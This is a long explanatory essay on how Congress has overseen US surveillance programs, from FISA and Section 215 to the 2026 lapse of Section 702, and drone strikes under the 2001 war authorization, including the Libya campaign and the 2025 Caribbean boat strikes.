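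FISA created a secret court of federal judges, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. To wiretap someone, the government must show the court probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one and is using the phone line or other facility in question. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the judges hear only the government's side. The attorney general can approve surveillance without the court for up to a year, but only on channels that only foreign powers use and that are unlikely to carry Americans' communications.

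The 1978 law exempted much of the NSA's surveillance. The agency needed a court order to target a particular American in the United States, or to tap a wire there for calls to or from the country. Otherwise, it could intercept communications abroad, and international calls sent by radio, without an order. In 1978 many overseas calls traveled by satellite, which counted as radio. Over the next two decades the calls moved to fiber-optic cable, which counted as wire, and foreigners' email began to be stored on American servers. As a result, the NSA needed court orders for surveillance that had once been exempt, although Congress had never decided to require them.

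Congress also declared FISA and the criminal wiretap law the "exclusive means" of conducting such surveillance, and it made unauthorized surveillance by officials a crime. It allowed surveillance without a court order for fifteen days after a declaration of war, which gave the president time to ask Congress for more authority. A president who ignored FISA would therefore be acting at what Justice Jackson called the "lowest ebb" of his power.

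### The program of October 2001

On October 4, 2001, President George W. Bush signed an order that let the NSA bypass the court. The agency could intercept calls and emails with one end abroad when its own staff suspected a link to terrorism. It could also collect metadata from Americans' phone calls and internet messages in bulk, including who contacted whom and when, but not what they said. Bush renewed the order about every 45 days.

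John Yoo, a deputy in the Office of Legal Counsel, supplied the legal theory. His first opinion on the program is dated November 2, 2001, four weeks after it began. He argued that the commander in chief has inherent power to spy on an enemy, and that nobody should read FISA as limiting that power unless Congress had clearly said so. Congress had come about as close to saying so as it could in FISA's exclusivity clause. In 2009 the inspectors general of five agencies reviewed the program and criticized Yoo for omitting *Youngstown*, the steel seizure case, and FISA's fifteen-day wartime rule. The White House had told no one else in his office about the program, not even its head, so nobody there could have caught the omissions.

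The administration told a few members of Congress. On October 25, 2001, officials briefed the leaders of the two intelligence committees, Nancy Pelosi, Porter Goss, Bob Graham and Richard Shelby, and Bush later said there were more than a dozen such briefings. The members could not discuss what they heard with colleagues, staff or lawyers. After a briefing in July 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller sent Vice President Dick Cheney a handwritten letter saying he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse" the activities. He kept a sealed copy. He had received only minimal notification and could not act on it without leaking.

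The serious resistance came from inside the executive branch. Jack Goldsmith, who took over the Office of Legal Counsel in October 2003, concluded that the law could not support part of the program, the bulk collection of internet metadata. In March 2004, while Attorney General John Ashcroft was in intensive care, his deputy, James Comey, refused to certify the next renewal. On the evening of March 10 the White House counsel, Alberto Gonzales, and the chief of staff, Andrew Card, went to the hospital to get Ashcroft's signature. Ashcroft refused and told them that Comey held his powers. Bush renewed the program the next day with Gonzales's signature in place of the attorney general's. Comey, Goldsmith and the FBI director, Robert Mueller, prepared to resign, and Bush backed down and stopped the bulk internet collection on March 19.

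That summer a judge of the surveillance court let the internet collection resume under a FISA provision on devices that record dialed numbers. Goldsmith had written a new opinion that allowed the interception of calls and emails to continue. He based it mainly on the 2001 AUMF, arguing that permission to use force included the intelligence gathering that normally goes with war. Congress as a whole knew nothing of the dispute, and the public did not hear about the hospital visit until Comey testified in 2007.

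*The New York Times* revealed the interception program on December 16, 2005, after holding the story for a year at the administration's request. The Justice Department then publicly defended the program by arguing that the 2001 AUMF had authorized it. Tom Daschle, who had led the Senate Democrats in 2001, replied that the White House had asked at the last minute to add the words "in the United States" to that authorization and that he had refused. Gonzales, by then attorney general, said the administration had considered asking Congress to amend FISA but that members had advised it would be difficult, if not impossible. His account seems a better argument against the program than for it, because an expected refusal is some evidence of what Congress wanted. In 2006 the Supreme Court also rejected a similar reading of the 2001 AUMF in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld*, a case about military commissions.

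### Why the telephone companies needed a law

The president commands the Air Force, but he cannot order a telephone company to break a federal statute. FISA and related laws allowed a company to help with surveillance if it had a court order or the attorney general's written certification that the law did not require one. After October 2001 the companies received letters saying that the president had authorized the work and that officials had found it lawful. Qwest, a carrier in the western states, refused to join. Its former chief executive later said it refused because the government had not offered a court order. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that the attorney general had approved all the letters except one. That letter, sent in the weeks after the hospital visit, relied on the White House counsel's judgment instead.

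After the program became public, customers filed about forty lawsuits. FISA lets victims of unlawful surveillance collect at least $1,000 each, so a company with tens of millions of subscribers could owe billions of dollars. The government could invoke sovereign immunity and the state secrets privilege, but the companies had weaker defenses. In July 2006 a federal judge in San Francisco refused to dismiss the main case against AT&T.

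The executive branch could do little about this by itself. It faced Forrestal's problem of 1947 again, because officials could promise not to prosecute but could not cancel a customer's right to damages under an act of Congress. The companies also grew wary of the other half of the program. A draft report by the NSA's inspector general, which *The Guardian* published in 2013, recounts that after the 2005 disclosures one company that provided telephone records preferred to have a court compel it to do so.

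In January 2007 the administration placed its interception of calls and emails under the surveillance court, but one of the court's judges soon interpreted FISA more strictly and collection fell. Congress responded that August with the Protect America Act, which exempted surveillance directed at people abroad from FISA's requirement for individual court orders. The act had a six-month sunset and gave companies no immunity for past conduct. In February 2008 the House let it expire instead of accepting a Senate bill that included retroactive immunity.

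The House gave way in July. The FISA Amendments Act of 2008 required judges to dismiss a suit if the attorney general certified that the company had acted on the kind of written request described above. An amendment to strike the immunity failed in the Senate, 32 to 66, and a judge dismissed the San Francisco cases in 2009. In return for the immunity, the act required the court to review the surveillance procedures every year, required the government to get a court order to target Americans abroad, and ended the new powers in 2012 unless Congress renewed them.

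Company liability gave Congress leverage that it never had over nuclear weapons, because the president had to ask for legal protection for the companies that only a statute could provide. But Congress used much of that leverage to erase the consequences of the earlier program. A company that received a similar request today could reasonably expect Congress to protect it again, and would have less reason to refuse than Qwest had.

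### Telephone records under Section 215

The government used a different legal basis to collect telephone records in bulk. In May 2006 it persuaded the surveillance court to order companies to hand them over under Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, the antiterrorism law Congress passed in October 2001. Section 215 let the FBI obtain "any tangible things," such as business records, if they were relevant to an authorized terrorism investigation. Government lawyers argued that the records of nearly every call in the country were relevant because the NSA had to be able to search all of them to find a terrorist's contacts.

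The court approved this and renewed its orders about every ninety days. No judge published, or apparently even wrote, a full explanation of how Section 215 allowed it until August 2013. NSA analysts were allowed to look up a number only if they had a reasonable suspicion that it was connected to terrorism, and could then follow the calls out to three steps of contact. In 2009 the government admitted to the court that it had been checking incoming records against an alert list of 17,835 numbers, only 1,935 of which met that standard.

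Section 215 was set to expire unless Congress renewed it. In 2010 and 2011 Congress did so without changing the text, which the court had interpreted very broadly. The administration had sent the intelligence committees a classified paper on the bulk program, but in 2011 the House committee did not pass it on to other members. Many who voted for renewal did not know about the program. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, who did know, could say on the floor only that when Americans learned how the government had interpreted the law "they will be stunned and they will be angry."

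They learned on June 5, 2013, when *The Guardian* published an order to Verizon that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had leaked. The next month Representative Justin Amash offered an amendment to cut off money for the program, and the House defeated it 217 to 205. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, concluded that Section 215 did not authorize the program. It found no case in which the records made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation.

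The leak also gave the American Civil Liberties Union standing to sue. In February 2013 the Supreme Court had dismissed a challenge to another part of FISA because the plaintiffs could not prove that the government had intercepted their communications. The ACLU was a Verizon customer and could now point to an order covering its own calls. On May 7, 2015, the federal appeals court in New York ruled in *ACLU v. Clapper* that Section 215 did not authorize bulk collection. The judges thought that a record could not be "relevant" to an investigation merely because it might become useful one day.

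The government argued that Congress had ratified the program by renewing Section 215 twice. The judges disagreed, because many members and the entire public had been unaware of how the executive branch interpreted it. They did not decide the constitutional question, and said that Congress could approve such a program if it did so unambiguously. The ruling limits the idea, common in war powers disputes, that Congress consents by letting a practice continue, because a renewal vote is weaker evidence of consent when members do not know how the executive branch interprets the law.

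Section 215 expired three weeks later, on June 1. On June 2 Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which revived it with a ban on bulk collection. Under the new law, the phone companies kept the records, and the NSA had to request those connected to a specific number or other search term. The NSA deleted several years of records in 2018 after finding that companies had sent it data it had no right to receive, and it later shut the program down. In March 2020 the House and Senate failed to agree on another renewal, and the expanded Section 215 lapsed for good.

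Congress had included a grandfather clause that kept the lapsed powers in force for any investigation begun before the expiry date. Since the FBI keeps some terrorism and espionage investigations open for many years, it could go on using an expired power in them indefinitely.

### Section 702 and its deadlines

Section 702, which the 2008 act also added to FISA, became the central surveillance authority. It lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a court order for each target. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence write a certification with rules for targeting people and for handling and searching what the agencies collect. If the surveillance court approves, the government sends directives to the companies for up to a year. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* (2026) explains that the judges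 never learn who the targets are and that a target need not be a foreign power or its agent. The intelligence agencies had 349,823 targets in 2025.

Those targets communicate with Americans, so the agencies collect Americans' messages too. The FBI and other agencies can search the collection for a particular American without a warrant. Congress renewed the law in 2012 and 2018 without ending these searches, and each time it set the next deadline at least five years away, according to *Mum's the Word on FISA Section 702 Reauthorization* (Marquis, 2025). Officials then disclosed that FBI staff had made hundreds of thousands of improper searches, including for suspects in the January 6, 2021, attack on the Capitol and for people who had protested the killing of George Floyd.

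In April 2024 a House amendment to require a warrant for these searches, with exceptions for emergencies and some cyber threats, failed in a 212 to 212 tie, according to The Record. The renewal then passed without it as the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, which made 56 other changes and expired after two years. The act barred searches whose only purpose is to find evidence of a crime, with some exceptions, and required the FBI's deputy director to approve searches for politicians and journalists. It also widened the range of businesses that must assist, because a court had ruled that one unnamed provider fell outside the old definition.

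Section 702 was due to end on April 20, 2026. House leaders could not pass a long renewal in time, so Congress extended the law for ten days. On April 29 the House passed a three-year renewal with new criminal penalties for abuse and no warrant requirement. The bill would have required FBI agents to get a government lawyer's approval before searching for an American, according to the text congress.wiki (2026) reproduces from the House record. It also included a permanent ban on a central bank digital currency. Fox News' *Congress extends controversial spy law for 45 days* (2026) reported that the Senate swiftly rejected the bill. On April 30 Congress passed a second short extension, which cleared the House 261 to 111.

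Wyden agreed to that extension after the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee promised to ask the administration to release a secret surveillance court ruling, as The Washington Times (2026) reported. In the ruling, issued on March 17, the court approved the program for another year but objected to tools that agencies used to filter the collection. It held that using such a filter to find an American's communications counts as a search and must follow the rules for searches, according to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit* (2026). The committee leaders asked for the ruling's release within fifteen days, but the administration had still not released it when a statutory deadline passed on September 13, according to Baratta (2026), in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*. Congress repeated the mistake of 2011 by holding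 its June votes without a public text of the ruling most relevant to them, although members at least knew that the ruling existed.

A three-year extension with moderate changes seemed possible in late May. Then President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing regulator known for attacking the president's perceived enemies, as acting director of national intelligence, and even Democrats close to the intelligence agencies withdrew their support. On June 5 a Senate vote to begin debate failed, with seven Republicans joining the Democrats (CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026)).

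On June 11 the House rejected another short extension, 198 to 218. Seven Democrats voted for it and nineteen Republicans voted against it, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026). House Democratic leaders called Section 702 critical but said they could not "in good conscience" renew it without significant reforms (Jeffries, Clark and colleagues, *Statement from House Democratic Leadership and Ranking Members Himes and Raskin*, 2026). Members then left for a recess, and the law expired the next day.

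### Why the surveillance did not stop

The 2008 act provided that any order, authorization or directive in force when the law expired would continue until its own expiry date. The surveillance court had issued its one-year approval in March, about five weeks before the original deadline, so the certifications run until March 17, 2027. Companies must keep obeying the directives issued under them.

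Some members doubted that this would work. Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said nobody had ever tested it in court. His Republican counterpart, Rick Crawford, worried that carriers would lose their protection from lawsuits. Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said companies had told Congress in 2024 that they would need more than a certification to continue, according to The Washington Times (2026).

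The Congressional Research Service points out that the law's transition rules expressly keep the liability protections in force for existing directives, which answers Crawford's objection. After the Protect America Act expired in 2008, the surveillance court ruled that a directive to Yahoo remained binding under a similar clause and ordered the company to comply. The Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026), an advocacy paper for reform, adds that Congress later strengthened the clause and that a company that refuses risks fines of $250,000 a day. Himes is right that no court has ruled on the present wording, but a company would have little reason to be the test case.

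Supporters of renewal had warned for months that a lapse would blind the intelligence agencies. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the NSA, told NPR that the lapse was not a horrific risk, though he thought it irresponsible to accept any risk that Congress could remove (Michigan Public, *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed*, 2026). By mid-July members of Congress had turned to other business, and Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) attributed the fading urgency partly to continued collection.

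A sunset is supposed to force the executive branch to persuade Congress to renew a program, because the program otherwise stops. Section 702's grandfathering clause weakens that pressure by letting the program run for up to a year beyond the date in the statute. The executive branch also chooses when to apply to the court, so it can secure a fresh year shortly before a deadline, as it did in 2026. The clause also helps members who want reforms, because they can vote no without causing an immediate loss of intelligence. As a result, neither side had to compromise in the June vote, and nobody had to vote for the program to continue.

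Under a hard deadline, the court's approvals would end with the statute, perhaps after a short wind-down period. Members have good reasons to avoid one, because a cutoff in the middle of an operation could lead to deaths, and a deadline would give great power to anyone willing to block a renewal over an unrelated issue. In June, for example, the president announced five days after the lapse that he would not approve a renewal unless Congress also passed his election bill, the SAVE America Act.

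The sunset also removed protections because it covered all of Title VII of FISA, which contained both Section 702 and the 2008 rule requiring a court order to target an American abroad. Orders already in force continue.

Once the certifications run out, the government will generally need an individual court order under the original 1978 procedure for each target, with probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. It could not do that for 350,000 people, and many of them would not qualify. In June two Republican committee chairmen, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, urged the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary. Trump said he was considering one (California Insider's *Spy Power Set to Lapse Amid Standoff Over Trump's Intel Pick* (2026)). Such an order might cover collection abroad, but using it for collection inside the United States would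 conflict with the exclusivity clause, as Bush's 2001 order did. It also could not give companies immunity.

### Renewal or reform

The case for renewal rests on how much the agencies use the program. *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (2026), from the Senate Republican leader's office, cites an official figure that Section 702 contributed to 63 percent of the articles in the president's daily intelligence brief in 2025. Officials also credit it with helping to stop an attack on a Taylor Swift concert in Austria in 2024 and with contributing to the 2022 strike that killed the al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahiri. George Barnes, a former deputy director of the NSA, told CyberScoop that the program had been valuable against foreign hackers. In Roll Call's *Turning down the lights on US surveillance authorities* (2026), Michael Mukasey, a former attorney general, and Jamil Jaffer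 called letting Section 702 expire an act of self-sabotage.

These figures come from the agencies that want the power, and the share of briefing articles that use the intelligence doesn't show how much it was needed. Still, few reformers dispute that collection against foreigners is valuable. They mostly object to agents later searching the collected data for an American's name.

Supporters of warrantless searches argue that the government collected the messages lawfully, so searching them is no new intrusion. They also say that getting a warrant would slow urgent investigations, and that agents often want to search before they have the evidence a warrant requires. Reformers answer that the government needs a court order to target an American directly, and that searching for an American's messages without one gets around that rule. The surveillance court has rejected the reformers' argument,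 but the federal appeals court in New York gave it some support in 2019, and a trial judge there accepted it in December 2024. The dispute matters more as AI analysis of Americans' data becomes practical, because agents no longer need time to read the results of a search.

Both sides cite the FBI's own numbers. The official count of searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 57,094 in 2023 and 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The Justice Department reviewed 9,089 searches from the year to April 2025 and put compliance at 98.6 percent by its most conservative estimate. But the true number of searches is unknown, because for some time the FBI did not count it as a search when agents used a filter to pick out the people in contact with a target and read their messages.

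The Justice Department's inspector general wrote in October 2025 that the widespread improper searches of a few years earlier had stopped, but that he could not conclude that the FBI's problems were "entirely in the past." *Jayapal Statement on Upcoming FISA Reauthorization* (2026) quotes that phrase in arguing for reform. The fall in searches looks real, since even the uncounted ones would probably not bring the total back to the 2022 level. The counting is not independent, however. The 2024 law ordered audits, but the auditors work from searches that the FBI has chosen to log, and the Justice Department, which supervises the FBI, answers to the same president. Gerstell considers the 2024 changes the most significant since 2008. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center replies that Congress largely wrote into law what the FBI was already doing, and that abuses had continued under those rules.

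The House bill of April offered lawyer approval, which would keep the decision inside the executive branch rather than move it to a judge, as a warrant would. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF 2026), a digital rights group, would let Section 702 lapse if Congress does not add a warrant requirement. The groups also want to stop agencies from buying from data brokers any information they would otherwise need an order to get.

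Britain settled some of the same questions in one statute. After Snowden's disclosures, the government admitted in 2015 that its agencies had collected telephone records in bulk under a vague clause of a 1984 telecommunications law. Parliament then passed the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which names each bulk power, including interception, hacking and the acquisition of communications records. A minister must approve each warrant and a senior judge must review it. If bulk interception collects messages from someone in Britain, officials need a further warrant aimed at that person to read their content, which is close to what American reformers want. The act has no sunset, but it required a review after about five years, and Parliament amended it in 2024. An earlier sunset helped produce the act, because a stopgap law from 2014 was due to expire at the end of 2016. British governments usually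 control the House of Commons, so they can meet such a deadline more easily than an American president can.

### The position in December 2026

The Democrats' midterm victories gave supporters of the old program a reason to hurry. Himes, who is in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, said Congress should act before January because "it's going to be a very different 702" afterward (Baratta 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, described a plan to attach renewal to the NDAA. Warner also wanted to renew it this year, while Wyden said he had never felt so close to real reform (Sledge 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*).

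The attorney general, the director of national intelligence and the CIA director wrote to Congress in November to urge renewal (Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Trump officials urge renewal of warrantless spying law*). On November 12 the Electronic Frontier Foundation and more than 25 other groups objected to renewing the law through the defense bill (the NDAA), because members would have little chance to debate or amend the renewal. Their objection is reasonable. Members would have to accept or reject the whole bill, so a warrant requirement that got a tie vote in 2024 might never get a separate vote.

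As of December 4, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), collection was continuing and it was not yet known whether the final defense bill would include Section 702. If it does not, the new Congress will have about ten weeks before the certifications expire on March 17.

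## Armed drones: a new weapon under an existing war authorization (2000 to 2026)

Congress has never had to debate armed drones as it has debated Section 702 at every deadline since 2008, because the war authorization used for most American drone strikes has no expiry date and does not mention drones. Congress passed it on September 14, 2001, about three weeks before a drone first fired a missile in combat. The Air Force had already armed the aircraft by then, and nobody had asked Congress to vote on whether it should.

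### Arming the Predator

In the 1990s the Air Force used the Predator, a light propeller aircraft that a crew flies by remote control, to send back live video from Bosnia and Kosovo. Crews could not attack a tank they saw, so they had to describe its position to pilots by radio. On June 21, 2000, General John Jumper ordered an Air Force office called Big Safari to fit the Predator with the Hellfire, an antitank missile that helicopters carried. Big Safari skipped most of the normal reviews for a new weapon, according to Whittle's *Predator's Big Safari* (2011).

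Air & Space's *Hellfire Meets Predator* puts the cost of fitting the Hellfire missile to the Predator drone at as little as $485,000. The main legal obstacle was a 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban ground-launched cruise missiles. Government lawyers had to decide whether a drone armed with a missile counted as one, and they concluded that it did not.

The CIA wanted an armed Predator so it could kill Osama bin Laden. In the autumn of 2000 it flew unarmed Predators over Afghanistan, and their cameras picked up a tall man in a white robe near Kandahar who was probably bin Laden, according to the 9/11 Commission. The Navy had ships within missile range, but a cruise missile took hours to arrive, and President Clinton's national security adviser, Sandy Berger, wanted some assurance that bin Laden would stay where he was. A drone carrying its own missile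 made it much less likely that he would leave before the strike.

In the summer of 2001, the Bush administration argued over who would fire the armed Predator. On August 1, by the 9/11 Commission's account, the deputies of the main national security officials concluded that the CIA could lawfully kill bin Laden with one, because the strike would be self-defense and so would not violate the presidential order against assassination. They left open who would pay, who would approve a strike and who would pull the trigger. George Tenet, the CIA director, wondered whether the country's leaders were comfortable with his agency firing weapons outside the military chain of command. Two of his senior officials said they would happily pull the trigger themselves. Tenet was appalled and told them they had no authority to do it, and neither did he. On September 4, the cabinet officials agreed that the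 armed Predator was needed but not ready.

The attacks a week later ended the argument. On September 17 President George W. Bush signed a secret order that let the CIA kill or capture members of al-Qaeda. On October 7, the first night of the war in Afghanistan, a crew at a control station in the parking lot of CIA headquarters in Virginia used a Predator to follow the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar, from Kandahar to a compound in the countryside. General Tommy Franks, the military commander of the war, ordered a shot that destroyed a vehicle and killed a couple of men the crew took for bodyguards.

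The agency soon used drones far from any battlefield. In November 2002 it killed Abu Ali al-Harithi, a suspect in the bombing of the destroyer USS *Cole*, while he was driving through the Yemeni desert. The strike also killed five other men, including an American citizen. Strikes in Pakistan began in 2004.

### Why money was enough

Congress's earlier decisions about the Predator were about buying it. Congress set up a joint office for unmanned aircraft in 1988, and in 1997 Representative Jerry Lewis, a California Republican on the defense appropriations subcommittee, led an effort to give the Air Force full control of the program. The House Intelligence Committee also urged the Air Force to consider Big Safari for the job. Members of Congress thus helped put the Predator in the hands of the office best able to arm it quickly, while it was still an unarmed surveillance aircraft.

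Congress came closest to voting on armed drones in the NDAA it passed in October 2000, which set a goal that a third of the military's deep-strike aircraft, those meant to hit targets far behind enemy lines, should be unmanned by 2010. Members who voted for the clause wanted bombers that put no pilots at risk, and were not deciding whether the government could watch one man for days in a country at peace with the United States and then kill him.

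Legally, an armed drone was an aircraft with a missile, and Congress had paid for both for decades. Once Congress had appropriated the money, the only remaining question was whether the president had authority to use force against a particular target, and executive branch lawyers answered it. The surveillance programs had needed telephone companies, which wanted protection from lawsuits, and only Congress could grant it. Outside the government, the drone program needed only contractors, and no customers could sue them. The Congressional Research Service's *Armed Drones* (2023) counts more than 14,000 drone strikes in Afghanistan, Pakistan, Somalia and Yemen between 2010 and 2020.

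### How sixty words reached Nigeria

The 2001 AUMF has one operative sentence of sixty words. It lets the president use "all necessary and appropriate force" against the nations, organizations or persons that he determines planned, authorized, committed or aided the September 11 attacks, or that harbored those who did. The purpose is to prevent future terrorism against the United States by the same nations, organizations or persons. The Senate passed it 98 to 0 and the House 420 to 1.

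The White House's draft would also have let the president use force to "deter and pre-empt any future acts of terrorism or aggression," whoever committed them. Congress removed that clause and tied the authorization to September 11. But it set no limit on place, time or weapon, and it left the president to determine who was covered.

Lawyers in the executive branch extended the law to new groups in stages. They began with "associated forces," a phrase the Pentagon used in 2004 to define whom it could hold at Guantánamo Bay. The idea came from wars between states, in which a country that joins the enemy's side becomes an enemy too. In 2012 Jeh Johnson, then the Pentagon's general counsel, said that an associated force was an organized armed group that had entered the fight alongside al-Qaeda and was fighting the United States or its coalition partners. Militant groups often don't announce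 that they have joined a war, as states usually do, so officials decided which groups qualified, and for years they kept the full list secret.

Congress gave this step some support in the NDAA for fiscal 2012, where it affirmed that the military could detain members of associated forces but stated that it was neither limiting nor expanding the 2001 law. Some members were still surprised by how officials read the 2001 law. At a Senate hearing in May 2013, a Pentagon official said the war against al-Qaeda could last another ten to twenty years and the existing law was adequate for it. Senator Angus King told the witnesses they had "essentially rewritten the Constitution here today."

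Officials also used the phrase to extend the war to new countries. They applied the law to al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen, which took its present form in 2009. In Somalia they first targeted individual members of al-Shabaab with ties to al-Qaeda, and in 2016 they declared the whole group an associated force.

The Islamic State (ISIS) did not fit, because al-Qaeda had publicly disowned it in February 2014 and the two were fighting each other in Syria. When the bombing of ISIS began that August, President Obama relied on his own constitutional authority, and his administration later cited the 2001 AUMF as well, according to Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder on War Powers Resolution 60-Day Clock for Boat Strikes*. Its lawyers argued that ISIS had grown out of al-Qaeda in Iraq, which American forces had fought for years, and that a quarrel between leaders did not end the president's authority.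 In February 2015 Obama sent Congress a draft authorization against ISIS that would have expired after three years, but neither house voted on it. An Army captain, Nathan Smith, then sued, arguing that he had been sent to an unauthorized war, and a judge dismissed the case.

The government reasonably argues that the law must cover more than the al-Qaeda of 2001, because militant groups split, merge and rebrand, and a narrower law would have been useless within a few years. That argument is fairly strong for a group that joins al-Qaeda's fight but weak for ISIS, because it extends a law about the people who carried out September 11 to one of their enemies.

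On December 25, 2025, American forces struck two ISIS sites in Sokoto State, Nigeria, with the Nigerian government's consent. The White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026), which Congress requires every year, cites the 2001 AUMF for those strikes and reports "No change" in the law's scope during 2025. The same report's opening summary lists Nigeria among the places where the president used force on his own constitutional authority. The inconsistency may be careless drafting, but it also suggests that the choice of legal basis matters little, since neither requires a new vote.

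### The CIA's separate route

CIA strikes follow the covert action rules. According to the 9/11 Commission's *Staff Statement 7*, the president often supplements the finding with a Memorandum of Notification for significant steps, which goes to congressional leaders. The War Powers Resolution does not apply to these strikes. Officials could not publicly confirm that the strikes happened, and Obama first spoke openly about the ones in Pakistan in January 2012.

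Christopher Fuller, a historian of the drone program, argues in *Talking about Capturing bin Laden*, a chapter on the Clinton years, that CIA managers insisted on extensive legal cover from the White House and Congress before they would take on killing. They remembered a recurring cycle in which the agency went too far, Congress investigated and stricter oversight followed. Fuller is arguing against critics, who often describe the program as the work of a spy agency out of control. Tenet's questions in the summer of 2001 fit Fuller's account well.

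But "Congress" in this argument means the members who received the secret briefings. They could object in private, as Senator Jay Rockefeller did over wiretapping, or try to cut off funds, but they could not approve or reject the program in a vote in front of their colleagues. Fuller's evidence counters the charge that the CIA acted without permission, but it does not show whether a few briefed members can give permission on behalf of Congress.

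The case of Anwar al-Awlaki, an American-born cleric who had joined al-Qaeda in Yemen, involved both routes. In July 2010 the Office of Legal Counsel concluded in a secret opinion that the government could kill him without a trial. It relied on the 2001 AUMF and reasoned that the criminal ban on killing Americans abroad did not apply to officials acting lawfully in a war. Al-Awlaki's father sued to stop the killing, but a judge dismissed the suit, partly because he considered it a matter for the elected branches. A CIA drone killed al-Awlaki in September 2011. The government did not release the opinion until June 2014, with parts blacked out, after a court ordered it to.

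### What Congress did do

The intelligence committees reviewed strikes as well as receiving notices of them. From about 2010, Senate Intelligence Committee staff went to CIA headquarters roughly once a month to watch videos of strikes and compare them with the intelligence behind each one. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee, said in 2013 that this review showed civilian deaths each year were typically in the single digits. Independent groups counted several times as many civilian deaths as the government did. The staff saw only what the CIA had recorded, and only after the strike. Committee members did not get to read the main legal opinions until February 2013, when they could delay John Brennan's nomination to run the CIA to press for access.

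At the end of 2013 Congress passed a notification law for what it called sensitive military operations. The law requires the secretary of defense to promptly send the defense committees written notice of any lethal or capture operation that the armed forces carry out abroad, except in Afghanistan. It does not cover the CIA. The notices are usually secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the Pentagon has been filing them. The Just Security backgrounder, written by former State Department lawyers, says only that the Pentagon might have filed them for the boat strikes of 2025.

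That same winter, members of Congress used their power over spending to keep the CIA carrying out drone strikes. Obama had wanted to move the strikes to the military, whose operations are easier to discuss in public. In January 2014 *The Washington Post* reported that a classified annex to the annual spending law blocked the transfer. Feinstein had said she thought the CIA was more careful than the military. Senator John McCain, who favored the move, objected to settling the question in a secret annex.

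Feinstein also raised the idea of a drone court in 2013, modeled on the secret surveillance court, to review targets before the government killed them. King suggested one for American citizens. James Robertson, a former judge of the surveillance court, replied that judges decide disputes between parties and should not approve killings in advance. Some civil liberties advocates feared that a secret court would make the killings look more legitimate without doing much to limit them. Both objections have merit, though they could also be made against the surveillance court, which hears only the government. No drone court bill reached a vote in either house.

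Presidents therefore wrote the rules that affected strikes most directly. In 2013 Obama required "near certainty" that no civilians would die in strikes outside war zones. Trump replaced Obama's policy in 2017, Biden replaced Trump's in 2022, and Trump restored his own on January 30, 2025. Mitt Regan found in his book *Drone Strike* that the strikes had not in practice met the "near certainty" standard, according to a review by Dickinson (2023), *Over-the-Horizon Drone Strikes in an Ongoing Global War*. Congress's one rule in this area requires the Pentagon to publish a yearly report on civilian casualties. That rule stayed in force when Trump in 2019 revoked Obama's order for a similar report that included the CIA.

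### Libya and the meaning of hostilities

Drones also changed how officials read the War Powers Resolution. In March 2011 the United States joined a bombing campaign in Libya under a United Nations resolution. The Office of Legal Counsel applied its usual test and concluded that the operation was too limited to need Congress's approval.

That opinion did not settle whether the operation could continue past the sixty-day limit, which ran out in May. By then NATO had taken command, and the American part consisted mostly of refueling, intelligence and occasional strikes, some of them by Predators. The White House told Congress in June that this did not amount to "hostilities." The acting head of the Office of Legal Counsel, which is often credited with this position, disagreed with it, as did Johnson at the Pentagon. Obama sided with Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, who told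 the Senate that the mission was limited, American troops faced little danger, the fighting was unlikely to escalate and the military means were modest.

On June 24 the House refused to authorize the operation, 123 to 295, but the same day it also refused to cut off most of the operation's funding, 180 to 238. The campaign went on until October.

Koh was careful to base his argument on all four reasons together, and on the role of NATO and the United Nations. But once the government had argued that strikes posing little danger to Americans might not count as hostilities, later lawyers could rely more heavily on that point.

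### The boat strikes

On September 2, 2025, the military destroyed a boat in the Caribbean and killed eleven people whom the administration accused of smuggling drugs for a terrorist group. *Killing Spree* (Isacson and Walsh, 2026) reports that the first attack left two survivors clinging to the wreckage, and that a second strike killed them. The administration's legal basis is a Justice Department memo that remains secret and is dated September 5, three days after the strike. John Yoo's first opinion on the wiretapping program also came after the program had begun.

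Trump reported the attack to Congress on September 4, so the sixty-day deadline fell on November 3. Just before then, the Just Security backgrounder said the administration was not arguing that the strikes fell short of hostilities, but officials were already making that argument in private. The Daily Herald reported that T. Elliot Gaiser, the head of the Office of Legal Counsel, told a small group of lawmakers that the deadline did not bind the administration.

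A senior official then explained the reasoning to reporters. Drones launched from ships carried out most of the strikes, from too far away for the boats' crews to endanger any American, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration argues Caribbean strikes do not meet requirements*. The official added that even on its broadest reading the resolution was about putting American service members in harm's way, and cited Justice Department opinions from the Reagan and Clinton years, Roll Call (2025) reported. The argument now rested almost entirely on the operators' safety, with Koh's three other reasons either dropped or given less weight.

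This reading has some merit. The resolution is about introducing American forces "into hostilities," and many members who voted for it in 1973 were thinking of the dead in Vietnam. But they were also thinking of Cambodia, where American planes kept bombing until that August, long after the ground troops had left, so it would be odd if their law did not cover that kind of war. The safety argument also has the unpleasant consequence that Congress has less say over killing targets who are less able to fight back.

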